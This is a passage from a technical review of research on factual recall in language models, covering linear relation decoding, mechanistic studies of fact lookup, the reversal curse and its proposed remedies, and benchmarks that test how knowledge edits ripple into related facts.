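2. For each prompt, they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
3. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W, and averaged o minus the Jacobian times s to get b.
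4. For a new subject, they computed β W s + b and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix to get a prediction.

The Jacobian approximates the direction of change well but underestimates its size, partly because the network rescales its states. The factor β corrects for this underestimate, and Hernandez and colleagues set it to 2.25 for GPT-J.

They tested 47 relations, of which 26 were factual and the rest concerned common sense, language and social bias. They kept only the examples that the model completed correctly, and counted how often the linear map and the full model gave the same first token of the object. In 48 per cent of the relations, the map reproduced the model's prediction for most subjects. Agreement in GPT-J averaged 59 per cent. With β set to zero, the map ignores the subject and always returns b, and this constant guess still agreed with the model 17 per cent of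 the time.

Hernandez and colleagues found some relations for which none of their linear methods worked well. For the chief executives of companies, no method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6 per cent of the time, although the model named dozens of them correctly. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. These failures show that a model can recall a fact reliably without encoding it in this linear form.

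Like other probes, a linear map might decode information that the model never uses. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues used the map in reverse to compute the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", added it to the state for Miles Davis, and let the model continue. They chose the layer for each relation to maximize the success rate of this intervention. Averaged over relations, the new object became GPT-J's top prediction 81 per cent of the time, which shows that the directions the map identifies affect the answer. But the success rate exceeded the agreement score for almost all relations, so an intervention can succeed even where the linear map describes the model's ordinary computation poorly.

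Later work used trained probes and more data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear map for each relation on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested it on the rest by ranking all candidate objects. The rankings were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Linear structure was widespread but uneven, with average scores across models at the best layer of 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films.

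The maps can also recover facts from the subject's state that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the fact. GPT-J's top prediction was the true object 2 per cent of the time, but the linear map for the relation, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true object first in 54 per cent of cases. Most of these states still encoded the right answer, and the repeated falsehood evidently overrode it at a later step.

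### Looking up an athlete's sport

Linear decoding describes how a model reads an attribute from its representation of a subject, but not how the MLP layers put the attribute there. Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tried to explain this at the level of single neurons in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B identifies which of three sports an athlete plays, a deliberately narrow task. The data were 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. The threshold helps exclude lucky guesses. A model guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, and filtering for correct answers alone would keep those cases.

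They simplified the model in stages and checked its accuracy after each one. By the end, one attention head in layer 16 (counting from 0) mattered most. From that layer onwards, they replaced all of the model's processing of the name's last token with a three-way linear classifier. They computed the classifier's weights from the head's matrices and the unembedding vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell from 100 to 98 per cent. The classifier is a linear map for one relation, as Hernandez and colleagues would predict, but here the researchers derived it from the weights of a component the model uses.

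The same classifier could identify the athlete's sport with about 90 per cent accuracy as early as layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the input contained only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport even when the text doesn't mention sport. This lookup is an easily checked example of subject enrichment.

The team also found that attention from layer 2 onwards mattered little at the name. For two-token names, the first two layers do something close to adding a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The sport is hard to read from this sum, because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum into a state from which the sport can easily be read. With all these simplifications, the reduced model still classified about 85 per cent of the athletes correctly, and including more MLP layers raised this to 94 per cent.

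In this task, a linear readout recovers the sport after layer 6 but not after layer 1, so the MLP layers do more than recognize the name.

The next step was to explain how the five layers perform the lookup. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, illustrates the ideal case with Michael Jordan. One neuron activates when the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and its output weights then add vectors for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Beckmann presents this as a simplification, because models represent more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons.

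The Google DeepMind team found nothing so orderly, and said it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. It could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. Cutting the connections between layers damaged recall, though it should have done little harm if each layer independently recognized some names and added their sports. The results also did not fit a pure version of another idea the team considered, that early layers scramble the name into an arbitrary code, like a hash in computing, which later layers then look up.

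The team's explanation for the failure is that recall of arbitrary facts may have no simpler structure to find. An algorithm for addition has intermediate results that apply to every sum, but knowing that one Michael plays basketball is little help in predicting another's sport. A network can memorize such pairs with any arrangement of weights that gives the right outputs. Some facts do follow rules of thumb, such as the link between a name's spelling and a person's language, and recall of those facts could have a more regular structure. The team recommended treating the early layers as a kind of extended embedding table for names of several tokens, and studying how later layers use the result. One study of athletes does not establish that all factual recall works this way, but *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg,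 2026) also found that recall usually needs several layers at the subject, and that more than one set of layers can be sufficient.

### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues hold that the last token uses the relation to query the subject for the right attribute. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that much of the selection happens by addition instead. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. For each attention head, they calculated how much its output at the last token directly raises or lowers the logit of each candidate word. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could split this contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

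They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect on the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers to the relation, such as a range of countries, with almost no regard to the subject.
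- Mixed heads draw on both positions and usually favour the correct answer in each.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

An invented example shows why such imprecise contributions can produce a precise answer. Suppose that there are only three candidate words, and that the heads add these amounts to their logits:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
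|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, the Colosseum | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation, "in the country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject's contribution alone would give "Italy" and "Rome" a probability of 47 per cent each. When the two contributions are added, "Italy" has 79 per cent. Neither contribution identifies the answer on its own, but only "Italy" receives support from both.

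Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. On average, performance did not fall. The result also helps explain why many of the wrong answers that a model ranks highly are either other attributes of the subject or other answers to the relation.

The knockout results fit both accounts. Blocking attention to the relation would remove a query, but it would also remove a boost to the logits of countries in general. Mixed heads, and subject heads whose attention depends on the prompt, are also compatible with some querying. The evidence for addition comes from a small, hand-written set of prompts, and the method measures only direct effects on the logits. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

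Causal tracing was unlikely to find the relation heads, because it adds noise only to the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead added noise to the words of the relation. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effects were at the last token of the relation, with MLP layers active from the early to the middle-late layers. They then compared the top 50 tokens at that position with 200 known answers for each relation, and concluded that the position gathers possible answers before the model selects one. Blocking MLP layers reduced this gathering more than blocking attention did. GPT-J and Llama 2 showed similar trends.

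In the examples they analysed, the last token of the relation is also the last token of the prompt, so some effect there is unavoidable, as it was for the late site in causal tracing. The finding that MLP layers at this token supply relation-related words still agrees with Chughtai and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues use the result to explain a side effect of ROME. After an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen, the model also gives Britain-related answers to questions about his wife. ROME makes its edit at the last subject token, before the relation appears, so the change can affect any later question about him. Liu and colleagues instead edit a middle-late MLP layer at the last relation token, with an added constraint to protect other subjects. They report that this is more than 30 per cent better than earlier methods at leaving the subject's other facts unchanged,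 which supports their explanation.

### Two facts in a row

All of these studies used prompts that name the subject. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" depends on a subject it never mentions, Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model answers "Austin", but it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin without first identifying Texas.

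They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that approximates their output using a larger set of features, each active on few inputs and easier to interpret than a neuron. They then graphed which features influence which others on individual prompts. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step path and a shortcut.

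"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested the two-step path by suppressing the model's Texas features and activating features for another place, taken from a different prompt. With California in place of Texas, the model answered "Sacramento", and with Georgia it answered "Atlanta", although the text still said Dallas. The model therefore represents the state internally and uses that representation to find the capital. The swap also worked for places that are not American states, such as China, but some of these needed stronger interventions, which suggests that they fitted less naturally into the computation.

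This goes beyond causal tracing, which can show that a state matters but not what it represents. It also gives a mechanism for answering the multi-step questions that researchers use to check whether an edited fact carries through to its consequences. The method has considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The substitute reproduces the model's MLP outputs imperfectly, which leaves unexplained remainders in the graphs, and the researchers group related features by hand. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they do not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, which a full account of extraction would need to do.

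## The reversal curse, 2023 to 2026

When Meng and colleagues published ROME, they noted that its edits work in only one direction. The following year, in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry when models learned facts through ordinary training rather than by having them written into a matrix by formula. Models that had learned "A is B" from text could not answer a question that gave B and asked for A.

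### Invented people, described in one order

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 had written the names and descriptions, so these facts could not have been in GPT-3's earlier training data. Thirty facts always put the name first and thirty others always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The training set contained 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents. The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in both directions, using wordings absent from the training set. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

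| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent is lower than the 96.7 per cent partly because a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name.

A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without ranking the right name first. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs, though 30 names per run are too few to exclude a small effect. In 11 of the runs, the random name was on average slightly more probable than the correct one.

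The reverse score stayed near zero when Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings and model size, used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1, or trained on 40,000 documents. They also fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. The models followed more than 80 per cent of the held-out instructions if the training text had put the question before the answer, and fewer than 7 per cent if it had put the answer first.

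GPT-3 could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples of the task, all four sizes of the model, the smallest with 350 million parameters, answered in the other order with 96.7 or 100 per cent accuracy. The reversal curse affects facts that the model has to retrieve from its weights.

### Tom Cruise's mother

To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33 per cent of the pairs, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

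The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 saw each fact in one order or both during training, and the test included only pairs that it had already answered correctly in one direction, so some drop in the other direction was likely. Its later training may also have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and found that they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

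### Evidence from pretraining

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences differs from pretraining on a large part of the internet. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied pretraining with a method that estimates how much a training sequence affects the probability of an output. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the sequences that most influenced the probability of "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before his name.

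They then wrote artificial training sequences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. The same happened with translation. In one example, a passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might still learn to generalize across word orders through processes that the approximation misses.

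Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled all the pretraining data by training transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They chose every attribute at random except the employer's city, which depended on the employer, so a model had to memorize the attributes. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), a companion study, describes three ways of varying the text: writing several differently worded biographies for each person, shuffling sentences, and replacing pronouns with full names.

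The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people and were tested on the other half. On ordinary questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", accuracy was 9.7 per cent when each person had a single biography and more than 96 per cent with five reworded and shuffled ones. On inverse questions, which give a person's attributes and ask for the name, accuracy was virtually zero whatever the model size or training method, unless the biographies already gave the attributes before the name. The models had stored the facts almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot be used as databases, which can find a record by any of its fields.

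Their models failed at other simple uses of stored facts too. A model that could give everyone's birth month could not reliably say whether the month was even-numbered unless it wrote the month down first. Writing down the relevant fact does not help with the inverse question, because the model would have to start with the name it is looking for.

### The prediction that training never asks for

The simplest explanation is that autoregressive training never rewards the reverse prediction. For a sentence of the form "A is B", the training loss is

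loss = −log P(A) − log P("is" | A) − log P(B | "A is")

Gradient descent lowers this loss by making B more probable after A. The loss has no term for the probability of A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, perhaps in the middle MLP layers. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B, but the gradient depends only on the current prediction. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this asymmetry in 2024 for a simplified one-layer transformer. In that model, training on "A is B" drives the forward probability towards one, while the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess.

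If this explanation is right, models trained with other objectives should do better on reversed questions. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. After training on facts with the name first, GLM answered about 80 per cent of the reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. But the two models also differ in ways other than their training objective.

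Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ran a cleaner test by changing only which words a model had to predict. They trained models with two objectives that hide words. One was BERT's. The other put a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the full sentence, so that an autoregressive model could learn to fill the gaps. Models trained with either objective answered reversed questions on all three benchmarks tested. When training never hid A, accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark under both objectives, so predicting A from B during training was necessary. It was close to sufficient for the autoregressive model on the simplest benchmark, but the BERT-style model succeeded reliably only when training hid both A and B.

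A masked objective leaves something unexplained. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to recover A from a B on its right, whereas the reversed question has B on the left. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by separating what a one-layer model stores from where its attention looks. In their account, a visible word B at position j adds the following amount to the logit of A at a masked position i:

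contribution = α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

The weight α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, and it does not depend on the words' positions if position enters only through attention. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model can then use the same value to complete "B is ___".

Jeon and colleagues tested this on small models that learned pairs of symbols in one order only. One-layer masked diffusion models answered 33.9 to 55.7 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, and autoregressive models answered none. Position encoding affected reverse accuracy as the theory predicts. For sequences of ten symbols, accuracy was 11.5 per cent when position vectors were added to the embeddings, which makes stored associations depend on position. It was 43.1 per cent with rotary encoding, which most current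 models use and which affects only attention, and 99.8 per cent with an encoding that only adds a distance term to the attention scores. The proofs cover one layer and rest on assumptions about how queries and keys vary together, though they also found the expected patterns in LLaDA.

On this account, Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are still different numbers. The difference depends more on which entity the model receives and which it has to predict than on word order. Training on "A is B" only trains an autoregressive model to predict B from A.

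### Sentences that state no new fact

Training data can leave many different weight matrices with a perfect score, and gradient descent tends to end up at a particular kind. This tendency is its implicit bias. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used it to derive the reversal curse for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. The model receives a subject s and a relation r, attends equally to both, and computes

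logits = ½ W z(s) + ½ W z(r)

where z(s) and z(r) are the vectors of the subject and the relation, and W is the product of two learned matrices. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent steers W towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This favours matrices of low rank.

The matrix below uses an invented couple, Alice and Bob, as an example. Its columns stand for the name in the question and its rows for the name in the answer. The model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, which fixes the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row at 1. The entry x, in Bob's column and Alice's row, would let it answer that Bob's wife is Alice.

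| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Alice | 0 | x |
| Answer Bob | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. Now add sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which fix the two zeros on the diagonal at 1. The nuclear norm is then about 2.24 if x is 0, and exactly 2 if x is 1. The cheapest matrix now contains the reverse fact, although no training sentence stated it. (The example omits the relation vectors and the competing answers.)

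Ma and colleagues proved the general result for two or more couples. A model trained on forward facts alone gives all the candidate wives the same logit, but adding the identity sentences to the training data gives the right wife the highest logit. The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the model encodes the two relations as inverses before training.

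The result carried over only partly to a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. When trained on forward facts alone, it answered none of the reversed questions correctly. Adding the identity sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model instead learned a shortcut and, at the end of training, answered about 60 per cent of questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". Accuracy on reversed questions reached about 50 per cent when the training data instead included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of each forward fact. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were one-token numbers and 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

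Ma and colleagues describe this as breaking the curse without reversing the training data. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes the model predict Alice from a description of Bob and the word "wife". That comes close to stating the reverse fact if the model can already work out who Alice's husband is. The method's success is therefore compatible with the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that the model has to predict A.

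### One entity in two places

Grosse and colleagues proposed that the reversal curse arises because a model's lower layers represent the words it has read, while its upper layers work out the details of its next word. The model reads the name in "George Washington was the first President" and has to predict it in "The first President was George Washington". Unless layers share weights, updating what the lower layers hold about Washington does not change what the upper layers hold.

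Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, developed a similar idea and began by removing names. They gave each entity its own vector and trained standard autoregressive transformers on facts about six pairs of inverse relations. The training data contained every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for another, and the tests asked for the missing direction. Models of 1 to 18 layers reached mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98, although these are the best scores of any checkpoint on the test facts. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to reverse facts without a special objective.

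Wang and Sun then gave the 50,000 entities in the first group, and those in the second, names of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0 per cent, whatever the depth of the model. They suggest two causes, both of which they regard as forms of the binding problem, the question in neuroscience of how a brain combines scattered information into one object. One cause is that the model does not connect an entity it reads with the same entity when it predicts it, as Grosse and colleagues had proposed. The other is that similar names activate overlapping sets of neurons, so that learning about one entity also changes another. If α and β are the activation patterns of two entities a and b in an MLP layer, one training step of size η changes the layer's output for a by

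Δa = −η ‖α‖² g(a) − η (α · β) g(b)

where g(a) and g(b) are the gradients of the loss for each entity. The last term is zero only if the two patterns do not overlap. ROME's formula has a similar term for overlapping keys.

To test the first cause, they changed the model to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. The model could then reverse facts to a considerable extent, but it did worse when it was deeper and when more entities shared a name. To test the second, they replaced the MLP layer that recognizes names with a memory layer that stores each name almost separately, and accuracy rose by a large margin. A wider ordinary network with about as many parameters improved much less. The memory layer did not help when the model still predicted names, so the split between reading and predicting entities appears to be the main obstacle.

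These designs depended on knowing in advance where the model forms its representation of an entity, and on each entity having exactly one name. Wang and Sun say the problem is far from solved. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with Wang and Sun's first experiment. A next-token model trained from scratch on 1,000 entities and 20 relations stayed near zero on 200 missing reversals, although its training data included the other 39,800 of the 40,000 forward and reverse sequences. The discrepancy might come from a difference in training length, since Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, or in how each study represents entities.

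### Remedies, and what they store

One remedy is to train models on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes "Seattle in is The Space Needle", so the model has to predict the tower after the city. The reverse-trained model did better on standard tests than a standard model trained on the same amount of text, and far better on reversal tests than one trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem even at trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many never appear in both orders.

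The other remedies change the objective, the architecture or the added sentences. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions in per cent. The tests differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Model | Facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-token training) | Llama; Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Invented celebrities | 0 or near 0 |
| BICO, a fine-tuning method of Lv and colleagues | Llama | Name-first facts | about 70 |
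| BERT's masked objective | BERT-large | Invented celebrities | 86.4 |
| Masked copy placed before each sentence | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Invented celebrities | 45.0 |
| BERT's masked objective | BERT-large | Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 |
| Masked copy placed before each sentence | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Comparisons of nonsense words | 16.7 |
| Identity sentences | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Invented couples | about 50 |
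| Masked diffusion | One-layer model | Pairs of symbols | 33.9 to 55.7 |

BERT-large scored much higher than Gemma on both sets of facts with less than a tenth of the parameters, so Gemma's greater size did not make up for its training objective.

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether a model that passes these tests stores one fact it can use in both directions or a separate entry for each direction. For 20 facts, they recorded MLP activations at the position where the model produces its answer, and measured the distance between the activations for each fact and its reverse. These were far apart under both masked objectives. In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

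To test whether a consistent transformation still linked the two distant states, the researchers subtracted the state for the reverse fact from the state for the forward fact, and trained a linear probe to tell this difference from the difference between two other facts. For the autoregressive model trained with masked copies, the probe did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For the BERT-style model, it mainly failed when the other fact had the same source entity. Neither result shows a special link between a fact and its reverse, and they conclude that both objectives probably teach the model the reverse as a second entry.

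Some of this distance is unavoidable. The states are taken just before the model answers, and the answers to the two questions are different entities, so even a single shared record might lead to different states. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that a shared record should still bring a fact and its reverse closer together than two unrelated facts. Another limitation is that their probe would miss a nonlinear link. Still, Jeon and colleagues' theory also suggests separate records, since Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are separate entries even in a model that handles reversed word order well.

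### A failure of logic?

Berglund and colleagues prefer to describe the reversal curse as a failure of meta-learning. In ordinary text, a sentence in one order makes its reverse more likely to occur as well, often in the same document. A good learner of text statistics would pick up this pattern and raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", but the log-probability test shows that GPT-3 did not. They write that the curse can also be seen as a basic failure of logical deduction in training, since "B is A" follows from "A is B" when the statement is an identity. They call this a simplification, because a language model learns to predict what people write, which need not include everything that follows from it, and a model might have drawn the inference without expressing it.

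The opposing view is that next-token training should produce this behaviour. Jeon and colleagues write that the failure arises naturally from an objective that reinforces only one of the two predictions, and the proof by Zhu and colleagues makes this precise for a simple model. Reversal is also not always valid. "A poodle is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a poodle, so a model that reversed every sentence would make other errors. Jeon and colleagues mention this risk and say that their theory does not address how a model learns which relations have an inverse.

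The dispute is about what a model could reasonably learn from its data. Wang and Sun argue that web text contains more than enough examples to teach the rule, so models' failure to learn it points to a defect in the architecture. Their experiment without names supports this, because a model trained with the same objective learned the rule once it had a consistent representation of each entity. The objective alone therefore does not make the curse inevitable, but the zero scores of models that learn from names show how reliably it occurs in practice.

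People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that humans also find it hard to identify a person from their attributes. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a complete inability to answer in the reverse order.

Controlled tests in 2026 still found the curse in newer models. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3, released in 2025, scored near zero on the reversed facts of Coda-Forno and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3 struggled with questions like the ones in their own study. A larger model's success on famous facts would not show that it has escaped the curse, because its training data probably state such facts in both orders. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, therefore used the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, whose facts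 are stated in only one order.

### What the subject's name gives access to

Causal tracing and ROME both single out the last subject token, the "le" of "Space Needle". The prompt "The best-known tower in Seattle is the" has no such token, because the tower's name is what the model has to produce. To produce it, the model must rely on weights that respond to "Seattle" and the words around it. A trace of one prompt does not show where these weights are. It can locate an association from a subject to an object, which is less than the triple (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) suggests.

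Berglund and colleagues cite the key-value account of MLP layers, in which a subject's key retrieves an object's value, as circumstantial support for the reversal curse. The curse is evidence that models store associations in one direction, but not that MLP layers store them. Ma and colleagues derived it for a model with no MLP layers, which is possible because any weights that training adjusts only to predict B from A can be directional.

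Using influence functions, Grosse and colleagues also found that, for simple factual completions, the influence of training text was concentrated in the upper layers of a 52-billion-parameter model, above the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had emphasized from causal tracing. When they restricted the calculation to the middle layers, the most influential sequences shared the query's topic more than its words. They took this as consistent with the view that knowledge resides in the middle layers.

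A masked diffusion model can recall a fact from either entity. Guo and colleagues repeated their traces on LLaDA with the subject hidden and the object visible, and found that the same early layers were involved, now at the object's position. They used this to design an editor that takes one statement and writes an entry for each direction, training the reverse entry to predict the subject from the new object. On a benchmark of reversed questions about edited facts, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream, while published editors for autoregressive models gained less than three points.

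## What an edit leaves unchanged or breaks, 2023 to 2026

To make an edited fact work in reverse, Guo and colleagues had to write a second entry into the model. Many other facts also depend on an edited one. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's answers should also place it in France and give its ticket prices in euros. From 2023, researchers tested whether edits carry over to such related facts and whether they damage facts that should stay the same. The results help show whether an edit changes a model's knowledge of the tower or only its answer to one question.

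### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the other facts that have to change when one fact does. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits across 54 relations, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Half of the edits are facts that had only recently entered Wikidata. The other half replace a true object with a false one of the same type, in 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects.

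One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then asks six kinds of question:

- Logical generalization: is Prince now Carminowe's sibling?
- Compositionality I: do the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's?
- Compositionality II: is Carminowe now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince?
- Subject aliasing: does the new fact also hold under Prince's full name?
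- Preservation: is Tyka Nelson still his sibling?
- Relation specificity: is his mother still the same person?

The first of these is a test of the reversal curse on an edited fact.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts that the model had known before the edit. Across models, the three editing methods they tested (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) averaged between 38 and 66 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on questions that used aliases was at least 86.8 per cent throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four other kinds of question in GPT-2 XL.

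| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

In a sample of 200 questions about related facts that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit, it repeated the old answer in 20.5 per cent, produced text such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and named a wrong object or wrote something unrelated in the remaining 34.5 per cent. The edits had thus disturbed most of these facts without updating them. Logical generalization was worse for popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on random facts and 5.5 per cent on popular ones.

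As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 points in LLaMA. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, much as GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt. The comparison is less useful for choosing a method, because a fact in the prompt has to be supplied again each time.

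### A new prime minister, an old spouse

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that chain several facts together. One of their examples runs as follows:

1. The model starts with two facts, (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). Asked who is married to the British Prime Minister, it should answer "Carrie Johnson".
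2. An edit changes the first fact to (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). Nothing is written about anybody's marriage.
3. The model already knows that Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty, so the correct answer is now "Akshata Murty".

A model that still answers "Carrie Johnson" has not used the edit, while one that answers "Rishi Sunak" has repeated the new object instead of taking a further step from it.

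MQuAKE contains chains of two to four facts, and Zhong and colleagues kept only those whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results in per cent on 3,000 chains with invented edits. In the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its intermediate steps.

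| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
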